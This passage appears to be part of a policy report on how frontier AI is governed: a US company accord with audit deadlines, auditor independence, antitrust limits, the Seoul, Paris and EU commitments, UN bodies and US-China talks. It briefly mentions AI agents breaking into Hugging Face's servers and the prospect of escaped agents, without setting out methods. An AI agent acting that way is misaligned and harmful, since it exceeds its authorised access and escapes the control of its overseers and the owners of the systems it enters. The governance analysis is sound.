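This is a small revision of a shared rule. In September the six companies accepted outside audits without saying when the audits would begin. In December, 65 days after signing the accord, they agreed on dates. The first is a common deadline for hiring auditors on 1 January, 93 days after the signing. It will then be possible to tell whether any company has missed it. By comparison, an amendment to the shipping treaty MARPOL takes at least 16 months to come into force after governments adopt it.

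The companies have agreed on the new text but still have to switch to it and keep to it. The new terms require little. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and the board committees need only "aim" to meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet every deadline in the table without changing how it trains or releases a model.

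Government officials also did much of the work by holding the meeting, agreeing the dates with the companies and publishing the result. They did not need to threaten anyone, and the accord gave them no power to do so. They provided a common text and a single date, which the companies had lacked while each was revising its own framework. The six companies had already promised to meet regularly, so they might have set dates without the task force, but they had not done so in the two months before it brought them together.

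### The six questions for AI companies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the only companies involved in all three arrangements.

| Question | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority (planned) | Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change? | Members and the Forum's expert groups, in practice | Undecided; three companies lead the planning | In practice, signatories and the task force |
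| How much agreement does it need? | Consensus among members, judging by its publications | Undecided | Each signatory's own consent |
| What happens to those who refuse? | They can ignore its guidance | Undecided | Nothing; Microsoft and Amazon did not sign |
| Who checks compliance? | Nobody | Certified auditors, and perhaps the Authority | Each company's own team, hired auditor and board committee |
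| Who punishes? | Nobody | Undecided | Nobody |
| What state backing exists? | Very little | None yet; the plan for federal oversight stalled | A federal task force follows progress but has no penalties to impose |

None of the three yet has a way to bind a company that refuses. The Joint Commitment has come closest to revising a rule that several companies share, though every signatory had to agree to the change. If one of the six had objected to the December deadlines, the other five could have adopted them but could not have made that company comply.

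### How real the threat of regulation is

The accord would have more force if the companies expected regulation should it fail, but the White House has given little sign that it would regulate. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Trump promised on the day of the signing never to stifle the technology's growth, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus on legislation as "elusive".

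Congress and the courts are less predictable. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). In November, several nonprofits sued five developers in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The bill has not passed, and a court may well reject the lawsuit. But another serious break-in would make both more threatening, so the companies have some reason to show they can control themselves.

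OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse it of violating a Californian law on computer access, and argue that its agents' acting autonomously does not excuse it. Cases like this could give the accord some legal weight, since American courts often look at an industry's own standards when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. The French lawyer Eric Barbry told the news agency AFP that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside", although he asked who would punish a company that broke one.

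California's SB 53 might also help. If a company copied its audit promise into the framework that SB 53 covers, the state's attorney general could enforce that promise until the company removed it.

Supporters of the accord think a light arrangement suits such a fast-changing technology. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with freedom to innovate, including in safety research. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step that leaves questions unanswered in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks.

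These views conflict less than they seem to. The companies can change a short voluntary text quickly, as they did in December, and a statute would probably have taken longer. But the December change required very little of them, so it is not evidence that they could manage without liability or regulation when a change would mean delaying a profitable model.

### Auditors that the companies choose

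The signatories promised to use an independent auditor but did not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could keep this promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or limit the audit to questions it expected to pass. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business relationships and an outside check on their work. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from such rules, but she describes the gap accurately.

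An auditor has more reason to be honest if an industry body can withdraw its certificate than if it risks losing only one client. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor earns $1 million a year from each client and values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, so keeping a client is worth $9 million. An honest but unfavourable report carries a 50 percent chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $4.5 million. If a dishonest report risks only that client, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 50 percent. If the auditor has six clients and an industry body could withdraw its certificate, exposure would cost it all six clients, worth $54 million. Honesty would then be more profitable whenever the chance of exposure was above about 8 percent.

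The Standards Authority's planned tasks include certifying auditors, so it could supply what the accord lacks. However, it would have to be willing to disqualify auditors, and most of its money would come from the companies they audit.

Outside certification had no clear effect on Responsible Care's results, probably because the auditors had no required level of safety or pollution to check against. The accord could have the same weakness. If each company writes its own minimum standards, even an honest auditor may confirm only that the company meets a standard it chose for itself.

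### Smaller companies and open models

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules but objects to a few companies writing them. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in keeping their rules off its own models. The American companies have an interest in rules that fit what they already do.

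Desai warns that smaller developers might not be able to afford a demanding audit. A standard could reduce this problem by applying only to models above a certain level of capability, and the working group's plan to start with the most capable models suggests it may take this approach. But the same three companies would help set that threshold.

李 reports concern that the Standards Authority could become a barrier to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and leave them little say in its standards. A company that runs its model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do neither for copies that other people run. A standard that required continuous monitoring of use would therefore rule out open release in practice, even if it applied equally to all developers.

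If the rules leave out developers of open models, and an open model becomes as capable as the models the rules cover, people who want to avoid the safeguards can switch to it. The companies that follow the rules then lose business without making anyone much safer. It would be better to give open developers a say in the standards before their models reach the threshold than to apply finished rules to them afterwards.

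### Antitrust law

Competing companies also take a legal risk when they agree on rules. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost regardless of the reasons for them. They judge most technical standards and exchanges of information more leniently, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

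A safety motive alone does not protect an agreement among competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court held that the association could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

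The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Warning one another about a way around their filters is fairly safe if they don't also share prices or product plans. The Frontier Model Forum says that its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance. A common method for testing models is probably defensible if outsiders can use it on fair terms. An agreement to wait 60 days before training the next model is much riskier, because it looks like competitors limiting what they produce. A joint refusal to deal with a company that rejects the standard could also lead to a lawsuit. So the law is most likely to obstruct rules that slow members down and heavy penalties for companies that refuse, both of which a stronger body would need.

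Government involvement can reduce this risk, depending on its form. The companies may feel safer agreeing on dates at the task force's meetings because one of its vice chairs is the chairman of the FTC, which enforces antitrust law. But state attorneys general and private companies can still sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but its answer does not bind private plaintiffs.

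Stockbrokers had firmer protection from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that it did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. The Standards Authority would copy FINRA but have no federal agency to approve its rules, so it could not count on similar protection. Congress could provide it by putting the Authority under a regulator or by exempting specific safety agreements. *Gordon* is also a reason to keep any exemption narrow, since the ruling protected a price-fixing cartel.

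## International norms for frontier AI

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, so it does not cover developers in China, Europe or the Gulf. Governments began trying to set shared rules for developers worldwide in 2023, when Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

### What companies promised in Seoul

At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu AI of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. Each company also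 promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

Under the text, each company may change how it meets the commitments as the science develops, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. There is no procedure for changing the commitments themselves, and nobody is responsible for convening the signatories to do so. The web page for the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records one update, in February 2025, which added companies to the list and brought the total to twenty.

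Each company chooses its own thresholds, so the effective rule can change while its wording stays the same. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, it published its reasons, as the Seoul text requires. It is debatable whether its new policy still amounts to a promise not to build a model it cannot make safe, and the signatories gave nobody the authority to decide.

Twelve of the twenty had published frameworks by the time of METR's 2025 comparison. That is a fair result for a promise without penalties, although the frameworks scored poorly when Stelling and colleagues graded them. Companies had a worse record on an earlier promise. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but three of them had still not given Britain's testing institute that access in late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in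 Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). It is much harder to find out whether a government tester was given access to a model than whether a company has published a framework, which anyone can see.

In Seoul, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. These would have given companies a common standard in place of their private ones. The Paris summit of February 2025 adopted no such thresholds. Its declaration was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and Britain and the United States declined to sign it. At New Delhi a year later, companies made new promises about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, but nobody amended the Seoul text.

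### A second attempt in Paris

The Seoul commitments came closest to being updated on 9 November 2026, when nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which builds on them. The developers promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including models still in training or used only inside the company. They also acknowledged the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open models.

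The signatories went further than in Seoul by accepting that national authorities should set or recognise safety standards and oversee compliance with them, but they agreed to no dates or penalties. Only five of the twenty Seoul companies signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nor did the governments of the United States and China.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day of the signing, calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version, posted the next day, adds verification. By then Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed. The declaration is not binding and so is easy to amend, which means the speed of the change matters little. Still, supporters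 of inspections can now point out that nine governments have called verification urgent.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it explains in detail how companies can meet legal duties that the EU's AI Act describes broadly. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers have further duties if their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

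Thirteen independent experts led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaigners, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and spring 2025. The experts decided which objections to act on without putting them to a vote, much as the chairs of an IETF working group do. They also met separately with the developers. The European Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about nine months after the work began and ten weeks after the legal deadline.

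The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. It covers four dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The companies had not managed to agree on such a list themselves. Signatories must also report on each model to the Commission's AI Office and usually let outside evaluators test it. They must report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious security breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

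About two dozen companies signed that summer, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the first signatories.

A company that signs the Code gets a ready-made way to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission mainly checks whether it is keeping to the Code. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act, but it has to prove this by some other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. A developer can escape the Act's duties only by keeping its models out of the European market, so refusing the Code is not a form of exit.

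The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is €3 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission had promised signatories some patience during the first year and has held its full powers for only four months. It is too early to know how it will treat a signatory that falls short.

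The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. A signatory could decline a revised version but would then have to prove compliance another way. The Act allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if the Code failed, which put the companies that helped with the first version in a similar position to California's groundwater pumpers after 2014.

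Under a separate procedure, the Commission can change the Act's computing threshold by a decision that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. This resembles tacit acceptance at the IMO, except that no member state can opt out. The threshold will probably need changing as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2026 can do what would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ in 2024.

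### A call from 21 countries

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint statement on frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By the next day, 21 countries supported it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The leaders want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.

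They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The last of these would help AI companies with their conditional promises, since nobody now announces when the conditions are met.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, and each can change its own law. But the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, did not join, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026).

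### The Security Council and the UN's new bodies

Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council could in principle impose rules on every country, as it did for terrorism in 2001, but this meeting was a briefing, not a negotiation.

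The speeches made a resolution seem unlikely. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Russia's deputy ambassador argued that each state should decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). The United States and Russia can each veto a resolution. China's ambassador called for closer international cooperation.

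The invited experts asked for more than the permanent members seemed ready to give. Yoshua Bengio, the AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and with systems to verify what states and companies do.

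The UN General Assembly created Bengio's panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wants the panel to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate policy (The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026)). Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. In September the panel published an account of the Hugging Face break-in.

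Shared facts can make a rule change possible, as the state's study of the water supply did for the pumpers in Raymond Basin. The agency that produced that study was acting for a court, but the UN panel cannot make a company hand over its records and has to rely largely on what developers disclose.

The same General Assembly resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers exchange views there, and the chairs summarise the discussion, but the Dialogue cannot adopt rules.

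### The network of testing institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to coordinate this work in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). A network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, began meeting that November. Its members include the United States but not China.

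Members of the network run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. They have found that small differences in method can change a score, which matters for any shared threshold. Suppose governments agreed to restrict models that could complete at least half the steps of a cyberattack. If one institute's method gave a model 45 percent and another's gave it 55, the same rule would allow the model in one country and restrict it in the other. The institutes can fix that kind of problem, but they have no authority to choose the threshold.

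### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held a round of talks on AI in May 2024 and then let them lapse. Aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) describes a May 2026 agreement to resume them as the end of a two-year freeze. The two governments described the agreement differently. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be an intergovernmental dialogue.

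Trump and Xi Jinping went a step further in Washington that September by agreeing on a channel for their countries to tell each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely. In November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing models before release. Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

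An incident channel is a modest start, similar to the warnings that Frontier Model Forum members exchange. Each country gains from early warning of an escaped agent, but a frank report might reveal how its own companies train their models, so both have a reason to report late or say little. Just before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) also notes that neither country has one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

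### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could agree on principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions, ran the talks that followed and published ten principles on 4 December. One is that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" (quoted in LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

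The Dumfries House Principles on AI have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement, according to Faisal (2026) in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*. Without a list, nobody can tell which companies have accepted the principles or broken them. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says only that people from these companies and others contributed, and that the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system".

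These arrangements have very different powers over the rules.

| Arrangement | What it can do to a rule |
|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company can revise its own framework; nobody can revise the shared text without a new agreement |
| Paris Declaration | Recommend, with promises from those who signed |
| EU Code and AI Act | Change it: the Commission can update the Code and fine companies that break the Act |
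| The 21-country call | Recommend |
| UN Security Council | Change it for every country, if no permanent member uses its veto |
| UN scientific panel | Supply shared facts |
| UN Global Dialogue | Recommend at most |
| Network of testing institutes | Supply shared facts and testing methods |
| US–China dialogue | Change it if both governments agree; so far they have agreed only to talk and exchange warnings |
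| Dumfries House Principles | Recommend |

### Developers outside any agreement

Even the EU's rules do not cover every developer, and some developers outside the shared norms are not far behind the leading ones. In December 2026 the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, that the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, is not on the Seoul or Paris lists. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

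How much this weakens an agreement depends on what the agreement covers. If benchmark scores fairly reflect a model's ability to plan cyberattacks, a filter that blocks this use of a closed model gives defenders about three months before attackers can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards. That delay is still useful if software companies use it to find and fix the flaws that the new model can exploit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected Chinese models to soon match the hacking abilities of the leading American ones, and treated this as a reason for the two governments to talk.

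Outsiders matter less for rules against accidents inside a company. If OpenAI monitors its training runs closely, its agents are less likely to break into another company's servers, whatever Moonshot does.

They matter most for delays. A single 90-day delay, the longest that Amodei has suggested making compulsory, would use up the lead over Kimi if Moonshot kept up its pace. But Moonshot might slow down too if the leaders did, since developers who are behind learn partly by studying the leaders' published methods and training on their models' answers. Nobody knows by how much.

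Other regimes have found ways to pressure outsiders. The ozone treaty restricts trade with them, and port inspectors can detain a ship regardless of where it is registered. The AI Act similarly covers any company that offers a model in Europe. This works much less well for open-weight models, because the Commission can fine a developer that does business in Europe but has no comparable way to stop copies that people have already downloaded.

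Advanced chips might offer more leverage, because developers need huge numbers of them and few companies can make the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has already carried out much of what it could threaten. It could offer to relax the restrictions if China accepted verified safety rules, much as richer countries paid poorer ones to join the ozone treaty. Many American officials would see that as giving away an advantage.

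Companies that have not signed one agreement may have signed another. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. These commitments overlap with the Seoul text on testing and transparency, so the two groups of signatories might have less to negotiate than their separate agreements suggest.

### Whether to create a binding body

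Supporters of a binding international body point out that an accident or attack in one country can harm all the others. Bengio told the Security Council that none of its members could contain the threat alone, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Governments also hesitate to adopt strict rules for fear that others will not follow, as British bank regulators did when they waited for the United States. If an international body could inspect developers, each government could base its own restraint on what others were actually doing.

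The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining. Unless states could check on one another, they could easily sign Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for such weapons and then break it.

Governments could also ratify a binding treaty once and let a qualified majority adjust its technical limits later, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone can. This would suit AI better than a fixed text, since a computing threshold may be out of date within a year or two.

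The United States objects that such a body would slow a useful technology. In February 2026 Kratsios warned against subjecting AI to bureaucracy and centralised control. The concern is reasonable, since a regulator that can block a dangerous model can also block a harmless one. But it is about how strict the rules should be, and a body with a narrow task, such as inspecting the few largest training runs, would not regulate most AI products.

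A harder problem is how long a new international body would take to set up. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957. If governments started now and took as long, a comparable body for AI would begin work in 2030. They could move faster by giving an existing organisation new powers, but they would still have to agree on those powers.

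How much inspectors could see is also uncertain. Training a frontier model takes a data centre that may use as much electricity as a city and is hard to hide from satellites. Running a finished model, or retraining it slightly to remove its safeguards, takes far less electricity. An international body could therefore more easily find out who was training the largest models than what people did with them afterwards.

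An organisation that could decide who may build the most powerful AI would itself be very powerful, and its leading members might use it to hold back competitors. The 21 countries had this risk in mind when they asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. China has proposed an alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which puts more weight on spreading the technology to poorer countries. The United States is unlikely to accept a regulator hosted by China, which would itself object to one designed in the United States.

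The 21 countries and the EU could start without the United States or China. Their combined market is large enough that most companies would rather meet a common standard than leave, and other countries could join later, as banks' home countries adopted the Basel rules. But the group could not inspect a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia without permission. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier training with only two signatures, but either government could then veto any later change.
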